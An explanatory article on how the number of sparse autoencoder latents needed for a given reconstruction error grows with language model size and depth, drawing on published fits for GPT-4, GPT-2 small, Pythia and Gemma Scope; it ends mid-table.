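# How sparse autoencoder size requirements grow with language model size and layer depth

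## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to need more latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how, use these autoencoders because many dictionary directions correspond to something a person could name, while single coordinates of an activation rarely do. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a direction in GPT-2 small that responds to text inside nested quotation marks, and directions in GPT-4 that respond to one concept in several languages.

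In practice the sum does not match the activation exactly. A larger dictionary gives a closer match but takes more compute to train, and the size needed for a given accuracy seems to depend on the language model and the layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that their public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Predicting the required dictionary sizes would therefore help anyone planning such a collection for a bigger model.

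### The residual stream and the dictionary

A transformer language model carries one vector per token position from its first layer to its last. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, then a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. The running vector is called the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab's course notes trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through it, and *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that they do so by writing features into small subspaces that later layers read. The number of entries in the vector, d, is called the residual dimension and is the same at every layer of a model. The language model under study is called the subject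 model, to distinguish it from the autoencoder.

The dictionary holds more directions than the vector has entries. The reason usually given is the superposition hypothesis, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, divide into four assumptions: activations are sums of independent features, each feature has its own direction, only a few features are present at any moment, and there are more features than dimensions. If this is right, a model can represent many features in few dimensions because few are present at once, and an autoencoder with a large dictionary has some chance of separating them if only a few of its directions can be active at a time.

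For a residual vector x, the standard autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b_pre, multiplies by a matrix with n rows, and adds a bias. It then applies an activation function σ that sets most of the n entries of z to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each column of W_dec by its entry in z and adds the results to the offset to get the reconstruction x̂. A latent consists of one encoder row, which is the direction it detects, and the matching column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The width of the autoencoder, n, is the total number of latents, and a latent is active on a given token if its entry in z is non-zero.

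Training adjusts the matrices to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. With at least as many latents as dimensions and no limit on how many may be active, the network could do this by copying its input, and the dictionary would reveal nothing. Earlier autoencoders used a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and penalized the total size of the entries in z, but this penalty also shrinks entries that should be large. Two newer designs limit the number of active latents directly.

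### TopK and JumpReLU

Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest values after the encoder multiplication for each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses k, which directly sets the number of active latents per token, and the loss contains no sparsity penalty.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The loss is the squared error plus a coefficient λ times the number of active latents, so a larger λ raises the thresholds and leaves fewer latents active. Because that number changes in jumps, its ordinary derivative with respect to a threshold is zero and can't be used to train the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the *expected* loss would change, using the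 values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

An encoder with five latents might give 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 on one token and 1.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on another. TopK with k = 2 keeps two values on each token, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.8 keeps three on the first and one on the second. The average number of active latents per token, called L0, is two in both cases, but JumpReLU keeps the four largest values across the two tokens. Gao and colleagues think that forcing every token to use the same number of latents is probably not optimal. They also point out that TopK without the encoder bias is a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token so that exactly k latents pass.

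In accuracy the two designs come out close. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU as good as TopK at equal L0 and often slightly better. The practical difference for comparing widths is that λ fixes L0 only indirectly. A researcher has to train several autoencoders at each width with different values of λ, see what L0 each one lands on, and interpolate to the L0 of interest. (The same paper does try a loss that aims at a chosen L0, by penalizing the squared relative distance from it.)

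### Normalized error

A raw squared error means little by itself, since activations differ enormously in scale between layers. Dividing by the error of a trivial guess fixes that. The normalized error is

mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and one is no better than always predicting the mean. Lieberum and colleagues use the same quantity under the name fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU.

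Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions and the dataset four tokens, with activations (5, 1), (1, 5), (5, 5) and (1, 1). The mean is (3, 3), and every token lies at a squared distance of 8 from it, so the baseline error is 8. Suppose the autoencoder returns (4, 1), (1, 4), (4, 4) and (1, 1). The squared errors are 1, 1, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. The normalized error is 1/8, or 0.125, so the autoencoder has left an eighth of the variance unexplained.

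The same autoencoder can score differently depending on the choice of baseline. He et al. report "explained variance" for their Llama autoencoders, but their formula divides the error by the squared length of x without first subtracting the mean. In the toy data the mean squared length is 26, so their formula gives a pooled error of 1/26 and an explained variance of 96%, whereas one minus the normalized error gives 87.5% for the same reconstructions. Figures computed in these two ways should not be compared with each other.

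Many papers also report delta loss, the increase in the subject model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. Delta loss does not always rise and fall with normalized error. The latent requirement defined below is based only on normalized error.

### From an error curve to a latent requirement

Train autoencoders of several widths on the same activations, hold the number of active latents constant, and plot error against width. The points tend to fall along a curve of the form

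L(n) = A·n^(−b) + E

Here b is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. A sets the size of the part that falls, and E is the irreducible error, which stays constant. The latent requirement is the dictionary width at which the error reaches a chosen target T, found by solving the same equation for width.

T − E = A·n^(−b), so n^b = A / (T − E), and therefore

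n = (A / (T − E))^(1/b)

In T − E = A·n^(−b), the right-hand side is positive for any finite number of latents n, so no width reaches a target error T at or below the irreducible error E. If T is just above E, the required width is finite but can be extremely large.

E is a fitted term that Gao and colleagues did not expect to need. An arbitrarily large autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly, even with a single active latent, by placing latents so densely that one always lies next to the activation. Gao and colleagues kept E because their curves fitted substantially better with it. The claim that no width suffices therefore extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data, and nobody has shown a hard limit there.

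Of the parameters, the exponent b has the least intuitive effect on the number of latents required, because it enters the formula as 1/b. With A = 1, E = 0.10 and a target normalized error of 0.20, the requirement is 10,000 latents at b = 0.25, 100,000 at b = 0.20, and about 4.6 million at b = 0.15. On a plot, the first two curves would not look very different. At 10,000 latents their errors are 0.20 and about 0.26, but the second needs ten times as many latents to reach 0.20.

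The ratio of ten depends on the target. At a target of 0.15, the requirements are 160,000 and 3.2 million latents, a ratio of twenty, and at 0.12 the ratio is fifty. So when two subject models have different exponents, a claim that one needs some multiple of the other's latents is meaningful only if it specifies the target. A difference in A, by contrast, has the same proportional effect at every target: doubling A at b = 0.25 always multiplies the requirement by 16. When the target is close to the floor, the requirement is as sensitive to the floor as it is to the exponent. With the target at 0.15 and b = 0.25, raising E from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the requirement from 160,000 to about 1.2 million.

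Measured values of the exponent b vary widely. Gao and colleagues found b to be about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, but only 0.04 for random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension (768). Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 14 times as many latents at the first exponent and about 34 million (2²⁵) times as many at the second. In the same experiments, error fell faster with width for TopK autoencoders than for the older ReLU design, so the number of latents needed depends on the training method as well as the subject model.

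### What has to stay the same

Because 1/b magnifies everything, a small distortion in measured error becomes a large one in width. At b = 0.25, measuring the reducible error 10% too high raises the apparent requirement by nearly half. Two models or two layers can easily seem that far apart for reasons that lie in the set-up. Seven conditions need to match:

- the number of active latents
- how close training came to convergence
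- the normalization of the inputs
- the context length
- the treatment of special tokens
- relative depth, meaning the layer's position as a fraction of the number of layers
- the share of dead latents, those that almost never activate

The three main public sources of measurements differ on most of them.

| | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject models | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 family | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
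| Active latents | exactly k on every token | an average, set through λ | exactly 50 in training, then 50 on average |
| Training length | to convergence, for the error-against-width curves | 4, 8 or 16 billion tokens, depending on width | a set schedule with learning-rate decay at the end |
| Input normalization | every vector centred and scaled to length 1 | one constant per site | one constant per site |
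| Context length | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens in evaluation | 1,024 tokens |
| Special tokens | first position included | no start, end or padding tokens | no start or end tokens |

The number of active latents, k, is considered first because increasing it makes reconstruction easier at any width. The task becomes trivial as k approaches d, the dimension of the activations being reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues saw the usual trends break down by k = 512, where the autoencoder used latents that were active much of the time and extra width made far less difference.

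Wider autoencoders need more training to converge. The same team found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times the latents need about four times the tokens. If every width gets the same number of tokens, the wide autoencoders stop training before they converge, so their errors are too high and the fitted b is too small. In the Gemma collection, every width from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁹ got 8 billion tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked that autoencoders with 2¹⁷ latents had converged by then on Gemma 2 9B, but the wider ones may not have. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders for early layers also needed noticeably more tokens than those for late layers.

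Normalization and the handling of special tokens both affect how much a few very long vectors count in the reconstruction error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the residual vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as the vectors elsewhere and very easy to reconstruct. In a 64-token context with one vector of length 10 and 63 of length 1, the long vector holds 61% of the total squared length. If the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly and has an error of 20% of squared length on each of the others, the total error is under 8% of the total squared length. Scaling every vector to length 1, as Gao and colleagues do, removes the long vector's excess weight. Dividing the whole dataset by one constant does not, because the constant cancels out of the normalized error, so excluding those positions becomes essential.

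Context length affects the measured error because later tokens are harder to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream error rose steeply from near zero over the first few tokens, then gradually leveled off. He and colleagues trained autoencoders on 1,024-token documents and ran them on 8,192-token documents. The error over the last 1,024 positions was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average L0 rose from 50 to 55. An average over 64 positions gives much more weight to the easier early tokens than an average over a thousand.

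Relative depth allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers. Comparing layer 12 in both models would mix the effects of size and depth. Lieberum and colleagues number layers from zero, so their middle layers, layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model, are the thirteenth and twenty-first, exactly half-way through each model. The layers they chose for the 27B model (10, 22 and 34 of 46) are about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through.

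Dead latents count toward n but contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own tests up to 90% died without precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by starting each latent with the same direction for detecting and writing, and by adding a small extra loss that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones miss. If the dead share grows with width, the error curve flattens and the requirement looks larger than it is. Definitions of a dead latent also vary. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without activation, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a similar cut-off of fewer than one activation in 10 million tokens. He and colleagues count a latent as inactive if it doesn't activate for 100,000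 tokens, and consider a share of about 10% satisfactory. A latent that activates once in a million tokens would usually be inactive by this definition but alive by the other two.

### Width or expansion factor, k or k/d

Even with all seven conditions matched, "the same size of autoencoder" can mean the same width n or the same expansion factor, n divided by the residual dimension d. If two subject models have different residual dimensions, autoencoders of the same width have different expansion factors. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a dimension of 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 4,096 for its 8B model. The other values in the table are calculated from these dimensions.

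| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual dimension d | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,096 |
| Expansion factor at n = 131,072 | 57 | 37 | 32 |
| Width at expansion factor 32 | 73,728 | 114,688 | 131,072 |
| k/d at k = 50 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| k that gives the same k/d as 50 in Llama | 28 | 44 | 50 |

Suppose a sparse autoencoder needs 100,000 latents to reach a given error on Gemma 2 2B and 150,000 on Gemma 2 9B. The larger model needs 50% more latents but slightly fewer relative to its residual dimension, with an expansion factor of about 42 compared with 43 for the smaller model. The number of latents matters for budgeting memory and compute, while the expansion factor is more useful for judging whether features multiply faster than dimensions. The residual dimension is also a poor proxy for model size across families, since Gemma 2 9B has more parameters than Llama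 3.1 8B but a narrower residual stream.

The number of active latents, k, can likewise be held constant or scaled with the model's width, d. If k is 50 for both models, the autoencoder has 50 coefficients to describe a vector of 2,304 numbers in one and 4,096 in the other, which arguably handicaps the wider model. Holding k/d constant gives the wider model more active latents, which is too generous if the number of features present on a token does not grow in proportion to d. I do not think either convention is neutral, but neither is wrong. Gao and colleagues held k at 32 for every subject model when they compared sizes within the GPT-4 family, so their result applies to constant k and does not show what happens at constant k/d.

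## OpenAI's comparison across the GPT-4 model family

Gao and colleagues studied how the number of latents needed changes with the size of the subject model, using a series of OpenAI language models of increasing size that includes GPT-4 and shares its architecture and training set-up. They trained TopK autoencoders of several widths, with k = 32, on residual-stream activations from five sixths of the way through each network, in contexts of 64 tokens. Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same normalized error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so multiplying the width by a given factor removed a smaller share of the reducible error.

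Gao and colleagues reported this result in two sentences and one plot. In the ICLR 2025 version, the plot's width axis has labels at 10,000 and 100,000 latents, and the errors range from about 0.6 down to about 0.2. A colour scale shows each subject model's pretraining compute from 10⁻⁶ to 1, presumably in units of GPT-4's compute, which the paper uses elsewhere.

A millionfold range of compute corresponds to a much smaller range of parameters, because developers usually train larger models on more text. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of scaling laws, describes Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. If OpenAI followed this advice, the parameter counts span roughly a factor of a thousand.

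That is a guess, because OpenAI did not disclose the models' parameter counts, residual dimensions or numbers of layers, or publish the fitted exponents. The plot supports the conclusions that models trained with more compute need more latents and that the slope differs between models. Someone planning a new autoencoder can't use it to work out how many more latents a subject model of twice the size would need.

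This comparison does not include GPT-2 small, which Gao and colleagues studied separately at layer 8, a layer they count as three quarters of the way through the network. Any comparison of GPT-2 small with GPT-4 has to rely on the separate width fits for the two models, and those fits differ in more than the size of the subject model.

### Training until the error stops falling

Researchers can decide when to stop training an autoencoder in two ways. They can fix a compute budget and find the lowest error achievable within it, even if the error is still falling when the budget runs out. Or they can train each width until the error stops falling, to within a small tolerance. Measuring the latent requirement takes the second method, which gives the lowest error that a width can reach with a given training recipe. Gao and colleagues used both methods, and their notation for the size comparison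 indicates that it is based on the converged runs. They consider the compute-limited approach arguably unprincipled, because researchers train autoencoders to obtain their latents, and a wider autoencoder has an easier reconstruction task.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder to convergence grows faster than its number of latents, n. In OpenAI's optimized code, most of the computation goes into multiplying each activation by all n encoder rows, so for a given subject model, total compute grows roughly as n times the number of training tokens. With the growth in tokens described earlier, compute scales as n^1.6 for GPT-2 small and n^1.65 for GPT-4, so ten times the latents requires about 40 and 45 times the compute, respectively.

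The token trends can't continue indefinitely. If tokens grow more slowly than latents, tokens per latent will keep falling until a typical latent would get almost no training signal. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million along the GPT-4 trend already cuts tokens per latent to less than a fifth.

The team acknowledges that the individual measurements behind the trends are noisy, especially for GPT-4. The number of tokens needed to converge depends on the learning rate, which the team swept only coarsely. In one sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, runs took 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens to converge. The largest learning rate at which training converged fell as 1/√n, and for the biggest autoencoders the team extrapolated the best rate from smaller ones.

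### The joint law for GPT-4

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues published a single formula that covers both the width and the number of active latents:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The six coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first exponential is the part of the error that falls with width, and the second is the irreducible error. Once k has a value, the formula reduces to the curve A·n^(−b) + E from the previous section. At k = 32, where ln k is 3.466, the three parameters are

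b = 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466 ≈ 0.163

A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) ≈ 1.49

E = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) ≈ 0.20

These values, and the predictions that follow from them, are arithmetic from the published fit rather than errors that the team measured. The fit gives an error of about 0.42 at 131,072 latents, 0.36 at 1 million and 0.30 at 16 million. Halving the reducible part of the error takes 2^(1/0.163), or about 70, times as many latents. Solving for width gives the latent requirement at each target:

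| Target normalized error | Latents required at k = 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19,000 |
| 0.40 | 230,000 |
| 0.35 | 1.3 million |
| 0.30 | 16 million |
| 0.25 | 1 billion |

The table also helps estimate how much subject models could differ. The fit gives GPT-4 an error of 0.53 with 10,000 latents and 0.43 with 100,000, so the lower errors on the size plot, down to about 0.2, presumably belong to the smaller models. If one of them reached 0.30 with 100,000 latents, GPT-4 would need about 160 times as many to reach the same error. That ratio applies only at an error of 0.30, and the plot does not show the smaller model's curve precisely enough to calculate the ratio at other errors.

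The lower rows of the table are less reliable than the upper ones. The plot of the joint law, like the size plot, has width labels at 10,000 and 100,000 latents, so the requirements in the millions are probably extrapolations and the one in the billions certainly is. Rounding in the published coefficients also makes these requirements uncertain. If each true coefficient is within half a unit of its last published digit, the requirement at 0.30 could be anywhere from 10 million to 25 million latents.

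Rounding is also the least serious source of error in a fit like this one. Sengupta and colleagues found that most of the scaling-law papers they surveyed did too little to validate their fits. They also cite evidence that the choice of optimizer, loss function and starting values can change the fitted coefficients considerably. The joint law has no error bars, so readers can't tell from the published numbers how tightly the data constrain it.

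The largest autoencoder in the study has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The team ran out of compute before it converged, so they left it out of the series of converged runs and plotted its best checkpoint alongside them. Further training could only have lowered its error, so the checkpoint gives an upper limit on the error achievable with 16 million latents but can't confirm the predicted 0.30.

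Another of the team's own fits casts some doubt on the floor. For the compute-limited runs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues give

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The floor here is 0.09. Both floors describe the same limit, an autoencoder of unlimited width with unlimited training, so at equal k they should agree. The plot of the compute fit carries no value of k, but this hardly matters, since the joint law's floor is 0.20 at k = 32 and still 0.16 at k = 512, the largest k in its plot. At least one of the two floors must be wrong as a statement about the limit, even if both curves fit their own data well.

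For the latent requirement this is a serious uncertainty. A target of 0.20 is practically unreachable under the joint law at k = 32, whereas with a floor of 0.09 it would be an ordinary, if expensive, target. (One can't simply put the lower floor into the joint law and keep everything else, because a fit with a different floor would also have a different exponent.)

### More active latents steepen the curve

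The negative γ in the joint law means that the error falls faster with width when more latents are active. The effect is large over the range of k that the team plotted. These values are again arithmetic from the published coefficients:

| k | Exponent b | Irreducible error E | Increase in latents that halves the reducible part | Latents required for an error of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.20 | 71× | 230,000 |
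| 64 | 0.192 | 0.19 | 37× | 67,000 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.18 | 23× | 28,000 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.17 | 16× | 15,000 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.16 | 12× | 8,900 |

Doubling k from 32 to 64 cuts the number of latents required at 0.40 by more than two thirds. The figure of 230,000 latents for GPT-4 therefore depends on k as well as on the model.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) later found a similar steepening in text embeddings, in which a single vector represents a whole document. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the abstracts of 153,000 computer-science papers and 272,000 astrophysics papers into vectors, then trained separate TopK autoencoders for each field.

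On the computer-science abstracts, the exponent rose from 0.13 at k = 16 to 0.14 at k = 32, 0.17 at k = 64 and 0.18 at k = 128. On the astrophysics abstracts, it rose from 0.12 at k = 16 to 0.15 at k = 64, then fell to 0.13 at k = 128. O'Neill and colleagues say the exponent increases with k, which holds for all eight fits except the astrophysics one at k = 128.

The exception may well be noise. The widths ran only from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, a factor of four. Over that range, a 2% measurement error at one end shifts the exponent by about 0.014, which is as much as the exponent changes between some neighbouring values of k. In the astrophysics series at k = 128, the error even rose slightly between 4,608 and 6,144 latents, from 0.1033 to 0.1048.

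The embedding results therefore support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size. Their exponents also can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 exponents, because O'Neill and colleagues fitted a pure power law with no irreducible error term. Omitting that term makes the fitted exponent smaller. Between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, for example, the GPT-4 curve at k = 32 falls about as fast as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.095, although its exponent with the term included is 0.163.

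### GPT-2 small beside GPT-4

The GPT-2 small exponent of about 0.26 from Gao and colleagues looks much better than the 0.163 for GPT-4 at k = 32. Halving the reducible error takes 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 small and 70 times as many on GPT-4. Because the number of tokens also grows, the same halving takes about 70 times the compute on GPT-2 small and about 1,100 times on GPT-4.

This comparison is an uncertain second measurement of the effect of model size, because the passage that reports the small model's exponent of 0.26 does not give a value of k. The team's plots of the width fits for the two models average over several values of k. If 0.26 reflects such an average, comparing it with the GPT-4 exponent at k = 32 exaggerates the difference. At k = 128 the GPT-4 exponent is 0.221, and the comparison becomes 14 times as many latents for the small model against 23 times as many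 for GPT-4. At k = 256 the GPT-4 exponent is 0.25, almost the same as the small model's.

The other differences are harder to quantify. The activations come from three quarters of the way through one network and five sixths of the way through the other. The GPT-4 autoencoders needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training update, to train stably, and the GPT-2 small ones did not use it. Clipping made little difference to converged runs in the team's tests, so this difference is probably minor. The noise in the individual GPT-4 fits probably matters more. The two exponents are compatible with the trend within the GPT-4 family but add very little evidence for it.

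### How far the size result reaches

The comparison within the GPT-4 family avoids most of these problems because the subject models share an architecture, training set-up, relative depth and k, and the autoencoders share a training method. The ordering also holds across six orders of magnitude of compute, which would be surprising if it were an accident of noisy fits. It is reasonable to accept that larger models in this family need more latents for the same error at k = 32.

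The claim about the exponent is weaker, partly because a higher floor (the irreducible error) is hard to tell apart from a worse exponent over a short range of widths. If two subject models had the same exponent but the larger one had a higher floor, the larger model's curve would be flatter on a logarithmic plot from 10,000 to 100,000 latents, and a worse exponent would have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues published neither the floors nor the exponents for the size comparison. The difference matters in practice because extra latents can make up for a worse exponent but can't reach a target error below the floor.

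The comparison held k at 32, but larger transformers generally have wider residual streams, so k/d presumably fell as the subject models grew. Within GPT-4, lowering k reduces the exponent. The relevant quantity may be k/d rather than k, in which case some of the decline in the exponent would come from holding k constant. If the exponent depended on k/d as it depends on k in GPT-4's joint law, a residual stream ten times as wide would lower it by 0.042 × ln 10, or about 0.10, which is large compared with an exponent of 0.163.

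Nobody can calculate the real figure without the residual dimensions, which OpenAI has not released. OpenAI also reports no second series with k scaled in proportion to d, which would have distinguished the two interpretations. Whatever the cause, larger models do need larger autoencoders at constant k.

The choice of layer and context length also limits the result. Gao and colleagues chose a late layer because they expected it to contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. They checked other layers in GPT-2 small but report no layer sweep for the GPT-4 series, so autoencoder size requirements could grow faster or slower with model size at other layers. They also suspect that 64 tokens may be too short a context to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. If larger models use long contexts more than small ones do, the comparison understates how much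 their requirements differ in ordinary use.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude from OpenAI's result that the number of latents must scale with model size for effective reconstruction, but they do not mention that the evidence comes from one model family and one value of k. Their survey also warns that outsiders have difficulty verifying large experiments at industrial laboratories. Here the difficulty is that the smaller members of the GPT-4 series remain private, although OpenAI released its autoencoder training code and trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Other researchers can apply the method only to different models, so tests on open model families are the nearest thing to a replication.

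## Evidence from open model families of several sizes

The clearest numbers from open model families come from autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of small models. The number of latents needed seems to rise with model size, though not at every step up in size. Google's two Gemma Scope collections of autoencoders are better suited to the question because they cover larger models and more widths. However, Google published their errors mostly as plots, and the main text of its two papers gives no estimate of how the requirement changes with model size.

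### Pythia at a constant expansion factor

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so they differ in little besides size. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on five of them, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Unusually, they used one autoencoder for all the layers of a model. Each layer's residual vector is a separate training example, so the input still has d entries, but the single dictionary has to cover every layer.

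The sparse autoencoders all used a k of 32 and an expansion factor of 64, so their dictionaries grew with the residual dimension. The last column of the table is estimated from these results, as explained below.

| Subject model | Residual dimension | Width | Normalized error | Estimated width for an error of 0.097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 32,768 | 0.097 | 33,000 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 49,152 | 0.106 | 70,000–89,000 |
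| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 65,536 | 0.081 | 20,000–32,000 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.095 | 114,000–121,000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.106 | 187,000–237,000 |

Lawson and colleagues describe the error as consistent across Pythia sizes. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the larger models had wider dictionaries. If the error stays level while dictionary width grows in proportion to the residual dimension d, then the number of latents needed also grows roughly in proportion to d. From the smallest model to the largest, d rises fourfold and the number of parameters twentyfold.

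The last column estimates the width each model would need to reach the same error. The estimates assume that error falls as a pure power of width near these values, with an exponent between 0.15 and 0.25, about the range that OpenAI's fits gave for GPT-4. If so, the 1.4B model needs six or seven times as many latents as the 70M model. The 410M model is an exception and needs no more than the 70M model. The published table gives one error per model with no spread, so it is hard to tell whether the 410M result is due to the model itself or to chance in one run.

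The 1B and 1.4B models make the most informative pair. They have the same residual dimension, and their autoencoders have the same width and the same k, so the comparison holds both k and k/d constant. The error is still 12% higher for the larger model, and removing that difference would take 1.5 to 2.1 times as many latents.

Sharing one dictionary across layers complicates the comparison between the 1B and 1.4B models, because the dictionary must cover 16 layers in the first and 24 in the second. Lawson and colleagues also found that residual vectors at neighbouring layers become more alike as models grow, which should make sharing easier. The published averages do not separate these opposing effects, but repeating the comparison with one autoencoder per layer would.

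At the same settings, Lawson and colleagues measured an error of 0.093 on GPT-2 small, 0.210 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.299 on Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma 2 2B has about twice the parameters of Pythia 1.4B and twice the error, even though its dictionary is slightly wider. The error rises far less between any two consecutive Pythia sizes. The families also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing models from different developers shows little about the effect of size itself.

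### Gemma Scope's series of widths

Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders of several widths at the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The table shows which residual-stream layers have an autoencoder at each width.

| Width | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁴ (16,384) | all layers | all layers | none | 4 billion |
| 2¹⁵ (32,768) | 12 | 20 | none | 8 billion |
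| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | all layers | 20 | none | 8 billion |
| 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 12 | all layers | 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion |
| 2¹⁸ (262,144) | 12 | 20 | none | 8 billion |
| 2¹⁹ (524,288) | 12 | 20 | none | 8 billion |
| 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 5, 12, 19 | 9, 20, 31 | none | 16 billion |

The row for 131,072 latents allows the cleanest comparison of all three models, because each has an autoencoder of that width about halfway through the network, trained on the same number of tokens with the same method. This comparison can show whether error rises with model size at a fixed width, but not how many latents the 27B model needs, because estimating how fast error falls with width requires more than one width. For the 2B and 9B models, seven widths are enough to plot an error curve for each model and read off the width at which it reaches a target error.

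Lieberum and colleagues plotted the errors against L0 but did not tabulate them. The main figure uses delta loss. An appendix plots normalized error, with the 2B and 9B models in one figure and the 27B model in another. The discussion compares residual-stream, attention and MLP autoencoders, but not model sizes. The team also released evaluation results for each autoencoder, from which readers can compile the numbers.

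Comparing autoencoders of different widths requires matching their L0 first. Lieberum and colleagues instead matched the sparsity coefficient λ, and at the same λ a wider autoencoder tends to have a lower L0. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists the L0 of the released autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The L0 of the densest autoencoder at each width falls with every doubling, from 445 at 16,384 latents through 360, 297, 264 and 243 to 227 at 524,288 latents. These six autoencoders presumably share the smallest λ.

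Comparing those six directly would understate the benefit of width, because the widest autoencoder has only half as many active latents. Under OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4, for example, going from 16,384 to 524,288 latents with k fixed at 445 lowers the predicted error from 0.37 to 0.24. If k also drops to 227, the predicted error falls only to 0.27, so the improvement is about a fifth smaller.

A better-matched set from the same list has L0 values of 82, 76, 72, 67, 67 and 65. The million-latent autoencoders are not part of the series because they used a different range of coefficients, but one of them has an L0 of 73, which fits this set. Interpolation would remove the remaining drift.

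Training length is harder to correct for. It has little effect on comparisons of model sizes at one width, because the autoencoders for every model were trained on the same number of tokens at that width, but the widest autoencoders may not have converged. If 8 billion tokens are enough for 131,072 latents and the number needed grows as n^0.6, an autoencoder with 524,288 latents would need at most 18 billion tokens but was trained on 8 billion, and one with a million latents would need at most 28 billion but was trained on 16 billion.

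Those are upper limits, so the wide autoencoders may have converged. If they did not, the 9B error curve may be the more distorted of the two, because autoencoders of a given width may need more training tokens on larger models. The slightly steeper token trend on GPT-4 is weak evidence for this. Undertraining could then make the larger model's exponent look worse than it is.

### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second collection, for the Gemma 3 family, that avoids several of these difficulties. It covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each size, the team trained residual-stream autoencoders at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, using the same four widths and the same three L0 targets.

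| Subject model | Layers | Widths | L0 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5, 9, 12, 15 | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7, 13, 17, 22 | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9, 17, 22, 29 | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
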